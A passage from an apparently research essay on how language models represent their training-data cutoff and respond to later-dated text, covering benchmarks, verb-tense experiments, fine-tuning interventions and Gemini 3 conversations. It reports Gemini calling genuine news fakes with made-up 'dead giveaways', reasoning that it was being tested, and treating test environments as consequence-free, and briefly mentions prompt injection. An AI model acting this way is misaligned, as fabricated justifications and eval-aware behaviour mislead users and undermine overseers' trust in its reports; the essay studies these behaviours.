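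Unlike evidence about a single page, evidence about the collection procedure bears on all later documents. In the case with 10 to 1 odds at December 2025, reading one plausible document with that date raises the model's probability that collection reached December 2025 from 1 percent to about 91 percent. A second document with the same date, from an unrelated source, then starts with odds of about 910 to 1 before the model considers its details. Several documents from different places could therefore be stronger evidence than one very detailed page, but only if they seem to have arrived separately, since a user who invented one may have invented them all.

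Fine-tuning can supply much more evidence than a prompt, because it can use thousands of later documents, which wouldn't fit in a prompt. But it also changes the model's parameters, so the comparison with Bayesian evidence becomes less exact.

The calculation also assumes that the model treats the prompt as an observation of the world. Chat models often treat it as something the user has told them. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* found that even models trained to adopt facts from the prompt as their own knowledge did so less for events dated after their cutoff, which they tended to attribute to the prompt. Those were small, instruction-trained models, and base models have had less training to separate a user's statements from everything else.

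### Problems with the calculation

A model whose estimate of its own cutoff has a standard deviation of four months is rather bad at working out that date. A perfect statistician with the same data would be far more certain, because the corpus contains no documents from the month after the cutoff and would probably contain millions if collection had continued. As models get better at dating text, the standard deviation should shrink, and so should the period of later text that ordinary uncertainty admits. The even-odds date is about three standard deviations after the centre, so a standard deviation of one month would admit only about three months of later text.

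The missing documents are much weaker evidence about whether collection will continue, because a batch that the developer hasn't gathered yet is missing from the corpus whether or not it will arrive later. A more capable model could therefore locate the end of its present data exactly and still assign the same probability as before to text from a later batch. This makes continued collection the stronger half of the argument, but its probability is also the hardest number to justify. Companies will almost certainly keep collecting, but the 2 percent in the example represents something less definite, the weight the model gives to a description of its data that includes what they collect next.

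The amounts r and f also vary from year to year. van Adrichem and colleagues counted phrases such as "In 2008" in the pre-training data of OLMo 2, an open model with a cutoff in 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pre-training and 2010 in the second. Mentions of a year don't show when the text was written, but these counts suggest that the amount of text connected with a year can peak well before the cutoff. A model that extrapolated the decline would predict little text about the years after the cutoff.

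Falsely dated text is probably spread unevenly across dates too. Magazines often carry a cover date some weeks after they go on sale, and websites announce events months ahead, so the first months after a cutoff should have a larger share of it. If f were ten times as high for June 2024, the odds of 67 to 1 would drop to about 7 to 1. For more distant dates, writers tend to prefer round years like 2050.

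Errors that give later text an earlier date, like those in talkie's training data, do not increase f, but they make the boundary harder to locate. Paleka and colleagues found a search result dated January 2024 that highlighted a Nobel Peace Prize announced in October 2024.

If r and f stayed constant, the odds could only fall as the claimed date moved later. But text-davinci-002 rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted the same article dated 2100. This may be because far less fiction claims the date 2100, but the model's erratic answers are weak evidence for any explanation.

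The example used the same r for a continued web crawl and for fine-tuning, but fine-tuning data may contain very little of the kind of text in the prompt. If all the continuations were fine-tuning, and the later data held only a thousandth as much newspaper text as the original collection, the odds that a newspaper page dated December 2025 was authentic would fall from 10 to 1 in favour to 100 to 1 against. A page that looked like a user's conversation with a chatbot might keep the 10 to 1 odds in favour.

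Finally, this argument may not describe how a model behaves, since the training loss does not determine how it treats later dates. If the model has learned that later dates mean fiction, it would treat later text as fiction despite a small chance that data collection continued. It might instead continue every realistic newspaper page as news, whatever the date, without relying on that chance.

The calculation also requires the model to use a single estimate of the cutoff for every purpose. van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by a model's verb tenses and the year it gives explicitly depend on different internal mechanisms. Such a model could treat a page as authentic later text when predicting a verb's tense and as fiction when predicting what happens next.

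## What models encode about the date their data ends

On the third view, a model may have no single estimate of its cutoff. Pre-training improves one next-token prediction at a time, and the loss does not require different predictions to use the same estimate of the date. Separate groups of parameters might determine verb tenses, the digits after a copyright sign and the names of office-holders, and each group could imply a different cutoff. A shared estimate might be an efficient way to make all these predictions, but training would not necessarily find it.

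Readers raised a similar objection when Hubinger and colleagues posted their paper online. The paper describes a model as a Bayesian network, a set of hidden states of the world connected by probabilities. One reader called this framing "extremely strong" and did not expect it to be true. The reply was that nobody expected a real model to implement such a network or literally reason back from a prompt to the world, and that both ideas were only "conceptual handles" for thinking about predictors. Another reader complained that the paper seems to assume that a language model has notions such as measurement and scraping, which this reader thought developers would have to design in or teach deliberately.

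The reply protects the framework but leaves a problem for the question about later text. Hubinger and colleagues write that the answer depends on how a model conceptualises its "cameras", and their plan for using models safely requires a fixed, physical conceptualisation. If nothing inside a network corresponds to "cameras", there may be no fact about whether it has a strict time bound. The network would still produce some continuation of a front page dated 2029, but that continuation might be little help in predicting how it would continue a forum post with the same date.

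Hubinger and colleagues point out that anyone who describes language models as loose collections of heuristics has to account for induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Induction heads show that networks learn some general mechanisms, but not that any mechanism keeps track of the date.

If a model has a single belief about its data cutoff, different ways of measuring that belief should give roughly the same date, and an intervention that changes the date on one measure should change it on the others.

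### Cutoffs that differ between sources and topics

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, introduced the idea of an effective cutoff for each source in a model's data. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured a model's perplexity on the opening of each version. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

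Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset whose copy of Wikipedia dates from March 2020, had their lowest perplexity on text from that month. RedPajama, an open model, had its lowest on text from mid-2019, even though its data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched RedPajama's training data and found that over 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages whose new releases still contain a lot of old text. Software that removes duplicates had missed many copies because they differed in small details such as spacing or citation numbers.

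The Pile avoided this problem partly because it included its copy of Wikipedia three times. A version of the model Pythia trained without the repeats had an earlier effective cutoff and a less distinct minimum. Falcon-RW's developers excluded Wikipedia's own website, but the model still fitted versions from around January 2020 best, because other websites reproduce Wikipedia's text.

These findings reflect the makeup of the training data more than anything a model encodes about when that data ends. Even a model that encoded the exact end date of each source would fit the versions from 2019 best if they made up most of its training data. The findings do make it harder to assign one cutoff to a whole corpus, since the newest text from a source may be only a small part of the total.

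*LLMLagBench* measures a model's knowledge of events rather than how well it predicts text. Its 1,713 questions cover news from 2021 to 2025, at about seven questions a week, and are meant to be impossible to answer before the event. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. An algorithm then looks for changepoints, the dates at which the average score shifts abruptly, and can find several for one model.

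Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell twice, from 1.25 for events up to February 2023 to 0.93 for events from then until December 2024, and then to 0.05 for later events. Its refusal rate rose from 29 to 47 to 95 percent over the same three periods. The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have pre-trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of newer text.

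Some of the changepoints may have causes other than the end of a training stage. Of the 35 models the paper lists, 11 models from nine developers have a changepoint on either 19 or 26 February 2023. It is unlikely that all nine developers finished a stage of training in the same fortnight. The models may have relied on the same web data, which became thinner after that point, or the questions may have become harder. The final changepoints vary much more from model to model, so they are better evidence of where each model's own data ends.

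Even the final changepoint depends on the topic. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 American economic facts from 1999 to 2026, including monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. Most questions offered four possible values. For these, the researchers counted only the cases in which repeating the previous month's figure would give the wrong answer. The accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021. In *LLMLagBench*, the same model's knowledge of the news lasted until September 2023, and Meta's stated cutoff is December 2023. The gap probably exists because far fewer documents give the exact dollar exchange rate for a particular month than report a major news story.

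### What models state about their own cutoff

The most obvious way to find out what a model encodes about its cutoff is to ask it for the date. *LLMLagBench* compares models' answers with the cutoff dates their developers give and with its own measurements.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's answer | Measured end of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
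| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | August 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

Every model's answer that misses the measured date by more than a year is too early. Sparse coverage of the last few months could explain a small error in this direction, but it is unlikely to explain GPT-OSS-120B's two-year error. OpenAI, which made that model, stated a September 2021 cutoff for its much older GPT-3.5. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave September 2021 as one of its answers. The web contains many conversations in which ChatGPT gives its cutoff, so newer models may be repeating a common sentence about a different model.

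A model can also answer correctly because its prompt states the cutoff date. According to *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), a study of how the date in a system prompt affects benchmark results, the template that wraps a user's message to a Llama model contains a fixed line giving December 2023 as the cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B may therefore have copied its accurate answer from the prompt.

The same study found that some dates made Llama models refuse tasks or question the date. Where a date lowered a benchmark score by at least ten percentage points, 11 to 52 percent of the answers contained a refusal or questioned the date. The templates of four other model families also print a cutoff next to the date, but refusals did not significantly reduce those models' accuracy. Several of them ignored dates from before their own cutoff, even though nobody can use a model before its cutoff. The ability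 to detect this contradiction seems to come from a particular family's fine-tuning.

Qian and colleagues tested whether models accurately report which individual facts they can answer. They listed every possible answer twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once as a guess. GPT-5 identified 76 percent of the facts correctly in a plain test but chose "I know this value" for only 38 percent. Within the period it demonstrably had data about, it could still answer 75 percent of the facts it had marked as unknown. Llama-3.3-70B made the opposite mistake. It kept choosing "I know this value" for facts dated up to early 2023, more than a year after the point where its accuracy had fallen to chance.

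The researchers also told GPT-5 to answer as if it were the last day of the month before each fact. GPT-5 then claimed to already know the outcome 1 percent of the time, down from 39 percent, but its accuracy hardly changed. The instruction changed what GPT-5 said about its knowledge without removing that knowledge, which is a serious problem for anyone who backtests forecasts.

All of these are chat models, which developers train to be modest about recent events. The models' statements are therefore poor evidence of what a model learns about its cutoff from pre-training alone.

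### The present year according to verb tenses

The verb-tense test by van Adrichem and colleagues avoids direct questions and works on base models. After "In 2015 there", the next word is nearly always "was", "were", "is", "are" or "will". The tense year is the first year y for which

P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there").

The tense year matched the year of the data cutoff for four of the 13 base models, fell before it for eight and after it for one. The average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for the Wikipedia method of Cheng and colleagues on the same models.

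Old documents probably explain much of this difference. A 2019 copy of a Wikipedia page moves the best-fitting version of that page towards 2019. But a document from 2019 does not contain the sentence "In 2022 there was a drought", unless it is fiction, so old copies have little effect on what a model learns about the tenses people use for recent years.

Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error only slightly, to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from one model, OLMo 2 7B, which switched tenses at January 2029 although its data ends in December 2023. It switched at 2024 when the prompt contained only a year, so a small change in wording can move the result by five years.

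The researchers also reversed the order, using sentences like "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the cutoff and dropped abruptly there. Because the year comes last, this drop partly reflects the probability the model assigns to each year. Training should produce such a drop, since the loss penalizes giving much probability to years that rarely appear in the data. The drop shows that pre-trained models encode the end of their data quite sharply in at least one respect. But a sentence that mentions 2027 may have been written in another year, so the drop does not show how the model would date a document.

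#### Word counts and single years

OLMo 2 is useful for tracing where the tense year comes from because its developer has published both the training data and intermediate versions of the model. The model was pre-trained first on a large general web corpus, then on a smaller selection of higher-quality text. van Adrichem and colleagues compared the models after each stage with two simple counting programs. One counted how often the exact phrase "In [year] there" came before each verb. The other counted verbs anywhere in a sentence that contained "in" and a year.

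| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact phrase count | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same sentence count | 2017 | 2023 |

When the data changed, the tense year moved forward by two years for both models and by four and six years for the counts. Within each stage the 1B model's tense year stayed nearly constant, and later fine-tuning did not change it much. A program that only counts phrases does not represent its data collection, but it passes the tense test about as well as the language models do, so passing does not prove that a model represents its data collection.

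The researchers then looked for the mechanism inside OLMo 2 7B. They ran the model on two prompts with different years and copied a small part of its internal state from one run into the other. Replacing the state along a single direction, at the last token of the year, changed the tense of the verb. Using a random direction did not. In the earlier layers, this worked even when the copied state came from a sum such as "999 − 1 + 1789 is", where the number has nothing to do with time.

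They conclude that the model retrieves a tense for a year much as it retrieves a fact about a person or a city. On this account, the model has learned that 2015 is past and 2030 is future, so it wouldn't need to store the current date and compare each year with it.

Results from 29 prompts that name an event instead of a year support this explanation. One of them, "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there", refers to the 2028 games. The past tense dominated for every event, whether before or after the cutoff. A model that compared an event's date with a stored present should have favored the future tense for the 2028 games. But the model might have failed to recall the date, or followed the strong tendency to write about events after they happen, so this test is weaker than the experiments on the internal state.

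### The answer to a direct question

The second measure is the stated year, the average of a model's answers to ten prompts that ask for the current year. For base models, the prompts are openings such as "Today, the year is". After pre-training, the stated year was 2011 for the 1B version of OLMo 2, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. It was 2016 for the 7B version, whose average confidence in the year it produced was under 6 percent.

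By this point there are several incompatible dates for OLMo 2 7B alone:

| Measure | Result for OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|
| Data cutoff | December 2023 |
| Best-fitting version of Wikipedia | September 2018 |
| Tense year | 2024 |
| Tense year and month | January 2029 |
| Stated year after pre-training | 2016 |
| Stated year after fine-tuning | 2023 |

Part of the disagreement in the table is what a consistent predictor would produce, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks that the model has no single belief. The opening "Today, the year is" could come from a document of any age. Even a base model that had encoded its exact cutoff date should spread its probability over all the years in which people wrote such sentences, so an average of 2016 with low confidence is reasonable. Different wordings should also give different answers, because they suggest different kinds of document.

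Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the models 54 prompts about recurring events, such as "The most recent Winter Olympics was held in the city of". The base models gave the answer that was current at the cutoff in 4 percent of cases and one that had been correct earlier in 81 percent. An earlier answer would be correct if the prompt came from an older document, such as one from 2015.

Fine-tuning removes this ambiguity because it trains the model to reply as an assistant at a particular time. After fine-tuning, both sizes of OLMo 2 answered 2023 to all ten questions, with 50 to 60 percent confidence. To separate the causes, the researchers fine-tuned the 1B model again without any examples containing a number of 1000 or more, which removed all years from the data. The model still gave one answer to every prompt that produced a year, but it was now 2021, with only 19 percent confidence. So learning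 to follow instructions makes the answer uniform, and the years in the fine-tuning data determine the exact answer and most of the model's confidence in it.

### Changing one date without the other

Interventions are a better test, because a consistent predictor could produce many of these differences. If the tense year and the stated year both depended on one stored date, changing that date should shift them together.

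The simplest intervention is to put a year in the system prompt. In the small model trained to use such statements, this nearly always changed the year the model stated but hardly ever changed its tenses. A version without this training named the right year in 50.7 percent of cases and switched tenses at that year in 1.4 percent. The researchers supplied years from 1900 to 2250, but both versions still switched tenses at a year between 2019 and 2030.

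Larger models were inconsistent, and neither the Qwen nor the Gemma family improved steadily with size. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B always stated the year in its prompt but switched tenses at that year in only 1.1 percent of cases, while the 27B version switched about half the time. Google's Gemma 3 4B was unusual because its tenses followed the prompt more often (40 percent of cases) than its statements did (23 percent). The largest model in this test has 27 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, one of the models in *LLMLagBench*, has a trillion, so the results may not carry over to the strongest systems.

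Next, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight copies of the 1B model on data in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. A shift of 18 years, for example, turned a sentence about 2010 into one about 2028 and moved the apparent present from 2023 to 2041.

| Shift in years | Target year | Stated year | Tense year |
|---|---|---|---|
| −35 | 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| −18 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
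| −15 | 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| −6 | 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| +6 | 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| +18 | 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| +35 | 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| +200 | 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

The stated year followed every shift. The tense year came close to the target for shifts of 6 and 18 years into the future and moved most of the way to it for the 35-year shift, but it stayed at 2020 for every shift into the past.

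Word counts could plausibly explain this asymmetry. Pre-training data contains a huge number of past-tense sentences about years like 2010 and very few about years like 2035. Shifting the dates in the fine-tuning data forward by 18 years turns ordinary sentences about 2017 into past-tense sentences about 2035, and there is little pre-training text about 2035 to outweigh them. To move the model's present back to 1988, the fine-tuning data would have to contain many present- or future-tense sentences about 2010. After a shift of −35 years, those could only come from sentences originally about 2045, which are rare. The same reasoning covers the shift of 200 years, which turns sentences about 1835 into sentences about 2035. An instruction dataset probably has too few sentences about 1835 to matter.

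The later targets are the ones that worked, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to make a model treat a later year as the present, but they worked only partly. The copies with targets of 2041 and 2058 first switched to the future tense later than before, but they predicted the wrong tense for many other years. When the researchers scored the models' tenses for all years from 1900 to 2250 against a perfect switch at the target year, these copies had losses of 1.24 and 1.52. A model that always gave both tenses equal probability would have a lower loss, 0.69.

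Weight editing, which directly changes a small set of parameters to alter one association, showed most clearly that the stated year and the tense year can each change almost without affecting the other. Edits aimed at the stated year reached the target in all eight cases and left the tense year between 2020 and 2023. Edits aimed at the tenses moved the tense year to within six years of every target, usually much closer, and left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

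These results are good evidence that small fine-tuned models do not store a single current year that they use for every purpose. They are weaker evidence about base models, which barely have a stated year. None of the interventions tested how a model dates a whole page of text, so a base model could still combine many clues into one estimate of when a document was written.

### What a tense can show about a belief in a cutoff

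The switch in tense stays so close to the cutoff that it may seem to support a strict time bound. A short calculation shows why it does not. Suppose that people always write about a year in the past tense once it is over, and in the present or future tense before that. If w is the year in which somebody wrote the text, then

P(past tense | "In y there") = q(w > y | "In y there"),

and the tense year is where this probability first falls below one half.

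For a model whose data ends in 2023, a strict bound gives the past tense zero probability in a prompt about 2026, because nobody in the data could have written about 2026 afterwards. The probability rises if the model assigns, say, a 2 percent chance to data collection continuing well past 2026, and if sentences looking back on 2026 in that longer collection would outnumber the existing sentences looking forward to it by ten to one. Both numbers are invented. The odds of the past tense are then 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17 percent. "Will" is still more likely, and the model's tense year is the same as under the strict bound. At the same ten-to-one ratio, the chance of continued collection would have to exceed 10 percent before the past tense became more likely for 2026.

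A switch near the cutoff therefore rules out only a model that gives later text a large share of its predictions. The exact probability of the past tense for years after the cutoff would be more informative, because it would be zero under the strict bound but not under the uncertain cutoff. However, novelists usually narrate the future in the past tense, as in "In 2050 there was one city left". A probability of a few percent for 2050 could therefore come from fiction as easily as from an expectation of authentic later text.

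Most of these prompts are also only three words long, whereas a front page dated June 2029 contains hundreds of clues about when it was written. Researchers have also found more general information about time inside models. Simple classifiers can separate past from future events with about 90 percent accuracy using a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. The model's familiarity with the past events might be enough to explain this accuracy, even if the model has no representation of a cutoff.

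### Where the three views differ

The three views differ on how sharp the encoded cutoff is, how a model processes text from after it, and whether training changes either.

| | Altered present | Uncertain cutoff | No single belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| How sharp is the encoded cutoff? | Sharp, with no weight on later documents | Spread over some months, with a small chance that collection continues | Different for tenses, facts and direct answers |
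| How does the model read later text? | As present-day text, fiction or error | As authentic if the details and the source make that likely enough | Differently for different kinds of text and different predictions |
| What does training on newer text change? | It moves the limit to the end of the new data | It also makes text from after the new data more plausible | It changes the associations it exercises and may leave others as they were |

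The shifted fine-tuning is relevant to the last row, and its results fit the third view best, because the same training moved one date in all eight copies and the other in only three. But its data contained no real information about later years. A more direct way to distinguish a limit that merely moves from an expectation that more text will follow would be to train a model on authentic text from 2024, then measure whether it has become more likely to treat a document from 2025 as authentic.

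## How models respond to text from after their cutoff

Researchers have measured how well models predict text from after their training data ends, and users have recorded how chat models reply to real news from that period. The two kinds of evidence need separate treatment because a model can predict a text well or badly without judging whether it is genuine, while the chat replies are mostly such judgments.

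### Perplexity on later text

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro et al., 2021) introduced the experiment that later work builds on. Comparing a model's perplexity in January and December can be misleading because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a 287-million-parameter model on equally large datasets and tested both on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. The time-split copy trained only on text up to September 2017, while the control copy's training data included other documents from the test period.

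| Test documents | Share of control's data from 2018–2019 | Control perplexity | Time-split perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (WMT) | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| Scientific abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |
| News (larger collection) | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |

The gap between the copies widened over the two test years. To test longer intervals between training and test data, the team trained 11 models on equally large datasets, with training periods ending at six-month intervals back to September 2012. The older the training data, the higher the perplexity on the 2018–2019 documents. A model with 60 percent more parameters had 5.5 percent lower perplexity overall, but its predictions went out of date just as quickly.

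A 2026 experiment found the same pattern in web text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three web datasets, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

Subtracting L(t, t) corrects for some years being harder to predict than others. The excess loss grew smoothly with the distance between the training year and the year of the text, whether the text was later or earlier. A model trained on a late year did worse on text from much earlier years, even though nothing in its training implies that such text is impossible.

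The loss did rise faster towards the future, probably in part because these datasets date each page by the year a program collected it. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DATEDGPT* that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. A 2020 collection therefore contains many pages from 2014, but a 2014 collection contains none from 2020. Changes in how pages were collected also matter. Common Crawl, the archive behind all three datasets, expanded its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct websites in the datasets doubled or tripled that year.

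Yan and colleagues trained twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each model's perplexity reversed direction at its cutoff, and they take this as confirmation that the model's knowledge ends there.

Companies with closed models usually don't release the probabilities that such tests require, so evidence on the strongest current models comes mostly from benchmark scores. All nine models in *Puzzling-Bench* solved a smaller share of the puzzles posted after April 2026 than of those from 2020 or earlier. Grok 4.7 had the largest drop, from 56.5 to 32.0 percent, and Claude Opus 5.5 the smallest, from 66.7 to 60.7 percent. But both have stated cutoffs of June 2026, so the recent puzzles are not from after their cutoffs. The recent puzzles may also be harder, and *Puzzling-Bench* has no control like the one in *Mind the Gap* to separate difficulty from the effect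 of a cutoff.

### Why a gradual rise points to missing knowledge

Perplexity can rise on later text even if a model treats the text as authentic. Suppose an article names a minister who took office after the cutoff. A model that accepts the article as authentic but considers 20 candidates equally likely gives the right name a probability of one in 20, which is a loss of 3.0 at that word. A model trained on text about the appointment would have a loss near zero. The rise in perplexity in the first row of the table corresponds to about 0.06 of extra loss per word, or 34 over an average article of 551 words. Eleven names, figures or events as hard to predict as the minister's name would account for the whole rise.

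The detailed results fit this explanation. Lazaridou and colleagues found that perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers. Names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi" were especially hard for the time-split model to predict. Common nouns contributed most to the overall rise because there are so many of them. Perplexity also rose faster for politics and sport articles than for lifestyle articles.

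*Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested open models on newly published text. The loss per character increased over time on BBC news but stayed flat on new Wikipedia articles. The researchers had GPT-4o classify a sample of about 500 texts, and it labelled 92 percent of the BBC items as recent and 98 percent of the Wikipedia items as historical. A new article titled "History of India" contains little that wasn't already in an older model's training data. The loss on scientific abstracts fell sharply around March 2024. Zhu and colleagues suspect that people had begun to write more like language models, which would make later text easier to predict.

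Models can also use facts from after their cutoff when the prompt contains them. Lazaridou and colleagues tested two models, one trained on news up to the end of 2008 and the other up to the end of 2009, on 10,000 questions about articles from 2009. Given each article, both models scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team asked models who held a given office in 2019 without providing an article, accuracy was substantially lower for models whose training data ended earlier.

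The team also tracked 287 words that were new or suddenly common in the test period, including "Novichok". The time-split model's perplexity on such a word was 695 the first time it appeared in a document, but 76 the second time if the first was still in the model's context. The model adapts quickly to the contents of a document from after its cutoff. This doesn't show that it treats the document as authentic, because characters' names also recur in novels.

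More generally, perplexity is a poor test of how a model explains a document's origin. Suppose that, after the date line, a model gives a probability of ε to the explanation that the article is authentic later text (L), and the rest to the explanation that somebody wrote it before the cutoff (N). Then

q(text) = ε × q(text | L) + (1 − ε) × q(text | N) ≥ ε × q(text | L),

and therefore

−ln q(text) ≤ −ln q(text | L) + ln(1/ε).

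If ε is one in a thousand, the model's total loss on the article is at most 6.9 nats higher than that of a model certain the article is authentic. Over 551 words, that raises perplexity by at most 1.3 percent, much less than the increases in the table. A model could therefore start by assigning a very high probability to later news being fiction and still predict it nearly as well as the certain model. If ε is exactly zero, the formula sets no limit, but the model might still predict the article well as a skilful imitation of a newspaper.

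Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, found that token probabilities don't reliably show even whether a model was trained on a document. They collected 429 statements and minutes, published between 2000 and 2026, from the committee that sets American interest rates. One of their scores, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of the least likely 20 percent of tokens. It separated the documents by period and type. The researchers then searched the pre-training data of OLMo 2 for exact passages from the documents. Among documents of the same type and year, the score did not separate those in the data from those that were missing. A score that can't show whether a model was trained on a text is unlikely to show whether the model treats that text as fiction.

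### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

In the best-known case of a chat model rejecting later material, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, a day before its release. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, the model's pre-training data ran only through 2024, and it insisted that it was still 2024. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results, it called them AI-generated fakes and described "dead giveaways" in the images.

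Karpathy then noticed that the model's search tool was off. With the tool on, Gemini 3 found the same headlines, apologised and wrote, "My internal clock was wrong." Since the material was genuine, the flaws the model had reported in the images were probably a justification for a conclusion it had reached on other grounds. A chat model's stated reasons for rejecting something are therefore weak evidence of why it rejected it.

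*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar problem in ordinary editing work. Its author asked Gemini 3 to edit some of their newsletter about recent events in AI. The summary of the model's reasoning that Google displays described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025, but the model treated that date as being in the future. It also treated GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, as part of this imagined future.

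Searching did not always remove the doubts. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered a question about who leads the US Department of War, but in its reasoning it had taken the search results for satire or an alternate reality because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. For another question, it concluded that the results were simulated and that the date in its prompt was a sign that it was being tested. When a user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, it considered in its reasoning whether the user wanted a forecast written as current news.

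A predictor could similarly interpret a front page dated after its cutoff as fiction, a counterfactual present, or a prompt someone typed to get a forecast. Despite its doubts, Gemini 3 Pro usually gave reasonable final answers.

The behaviour also seems to depend on the product. In an undated post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes converting a website with Google's coding tool, which offered to add links supporting some of the site's claims. The links did not work, and the model's explanation was that 2026 was in the future. The Gemini website gave the same user several current, working links. The user guessed that Google had tuned the coding model differently, but differences in search access or system prompts could also explain this.

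It is unclear whether Google's newer models still reason this way. The known cases are individual conversations, and people are more likely to post a strange reply than an ordinary one, so these cases don't show how often even Gemini 3 reasoned this way.

### Judging a text and continuing it

When a base model continues half a newspaper page, the page's origin matters only through its effect on the next-token probabilities. An assistant asked whether the page is real has to produce a reply, and its developers have rewarded some kinds of reply over others. A base model could therefore continue a real page as news even if its fine-tuned version would call that page a fake. The older authenticity tests on GPT-3.5 asked fine-tuned models for a judgement, so they don't show how a base model would continue the same text.

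Several findings suggest that fine-tuning strongly affects how a chat model responds to later events. *TiEBe* (2025), which tests what models recall about notable world events, found that accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 but fell for events from 2023 to 2025. Most models also refused more questions about the later period. One of these models, Sabiá-3, refused unusually often even for events before its stated cutoff, so missing knowledge can't be the only reason for its refusals.

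Gemini's responses also express doubt about more than dates. *models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini often treats artificial test environments as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. Doing much of a model's fine-tuning in artificial settings might teach it to expect them. Training against prompt injection, where instructions hidden in a document are meant to take control of a model, might also teach it to treat its input as unreliable. Both explanations are speculative, because Google has not published the training data or a base version of Gemini 3 that outsiders could compare with the finished model.

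Models with a different kind of fine-tuning offer a partial comparison. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models only on questions and answers from documents of its period. When a user asked the 2024 version "What is Claude Code?", about a product released in February 2025, it produced a made-up answer with no indication that the product might not exist.

Levine and colleagues began talkie's fine-tuning with material from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides. Talkie also answers questions about later times directly, and The Decoder reports that it predicts a second world war is unlikely. However, both models are small, and talkie's later fine-tuning used Claude models as judges and conversation partners. The users were also asking for information, whereas Karpathy presented evidence and asked Gemini 3 to accept it.

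If Gemini 3 learned to associate later dates with fiction during pre-training, its doubts may still have started there. Fine-tuning might then only have made the model express those doubts more often.

### What developers tell models about the date

The simplest guidance a developer can give is a line with today's date in the system prompt. Gemini 3 had such a line, and its reasoning treated the date as part of a fictional setting. *The Date You Didn't Set* found that some other model families also include the cutoff next to the date. This lets a model work out how old its information is, but doesn't explain why there is a gap or what to expect from it.

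If Gemini 3's data ended in December 2024, Karpathy was already using the model more than ten months after its cutoff, before its public release. An assistant that took account of how developers build and release models would expect the current date to be well after its cutoff and its search results to include unfamiliar politicians, products and prices. A developer could state this in the system prompt or teach it during fine-tuning.

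Researchers could test such guidance by giving a model the same genuine articles from after its cutoff under three conditions: with only the date, with the date and the cutoff, and with an explanation of the gap between them. They should also include forged articles, to check that the model doesn't accept everything with a late date.

Even successful guidance might change only what a model says about a text, and not how it continues the text. The current-year study found that a date in the system prompt could change the year a model stated while hardly affecting its verb tenses. An assistant could likewise learn to say that a 2026 article is real and still continue it with the politics of 2024.

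### The Gemini cases and the three views

Gemini 3's reasoning closely matches the view that a model predicts only an altered present, since it describes real events as a counterfactual scenario. But under a strict time bound, Gemini 3 would have rejected later text whether it came from a user or a search tool, and it accepted the headlines once its own search had found them. This behavior better fits the weaker version of the view, in which a model gives some probability to authentic later text but more to imitations of it.

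The uncertain-cutoff view would also predict the change after the search. Karpathy could have forged every article and image in the conversation, but could not easily have forged the results of the model's own search. The February cases are harder to explain on this view, because the search results came from separate outlets and the reasoning still labeled them satire or a simulation. Fine-tuning that taught the model to expect tests could have outweighed the search results.

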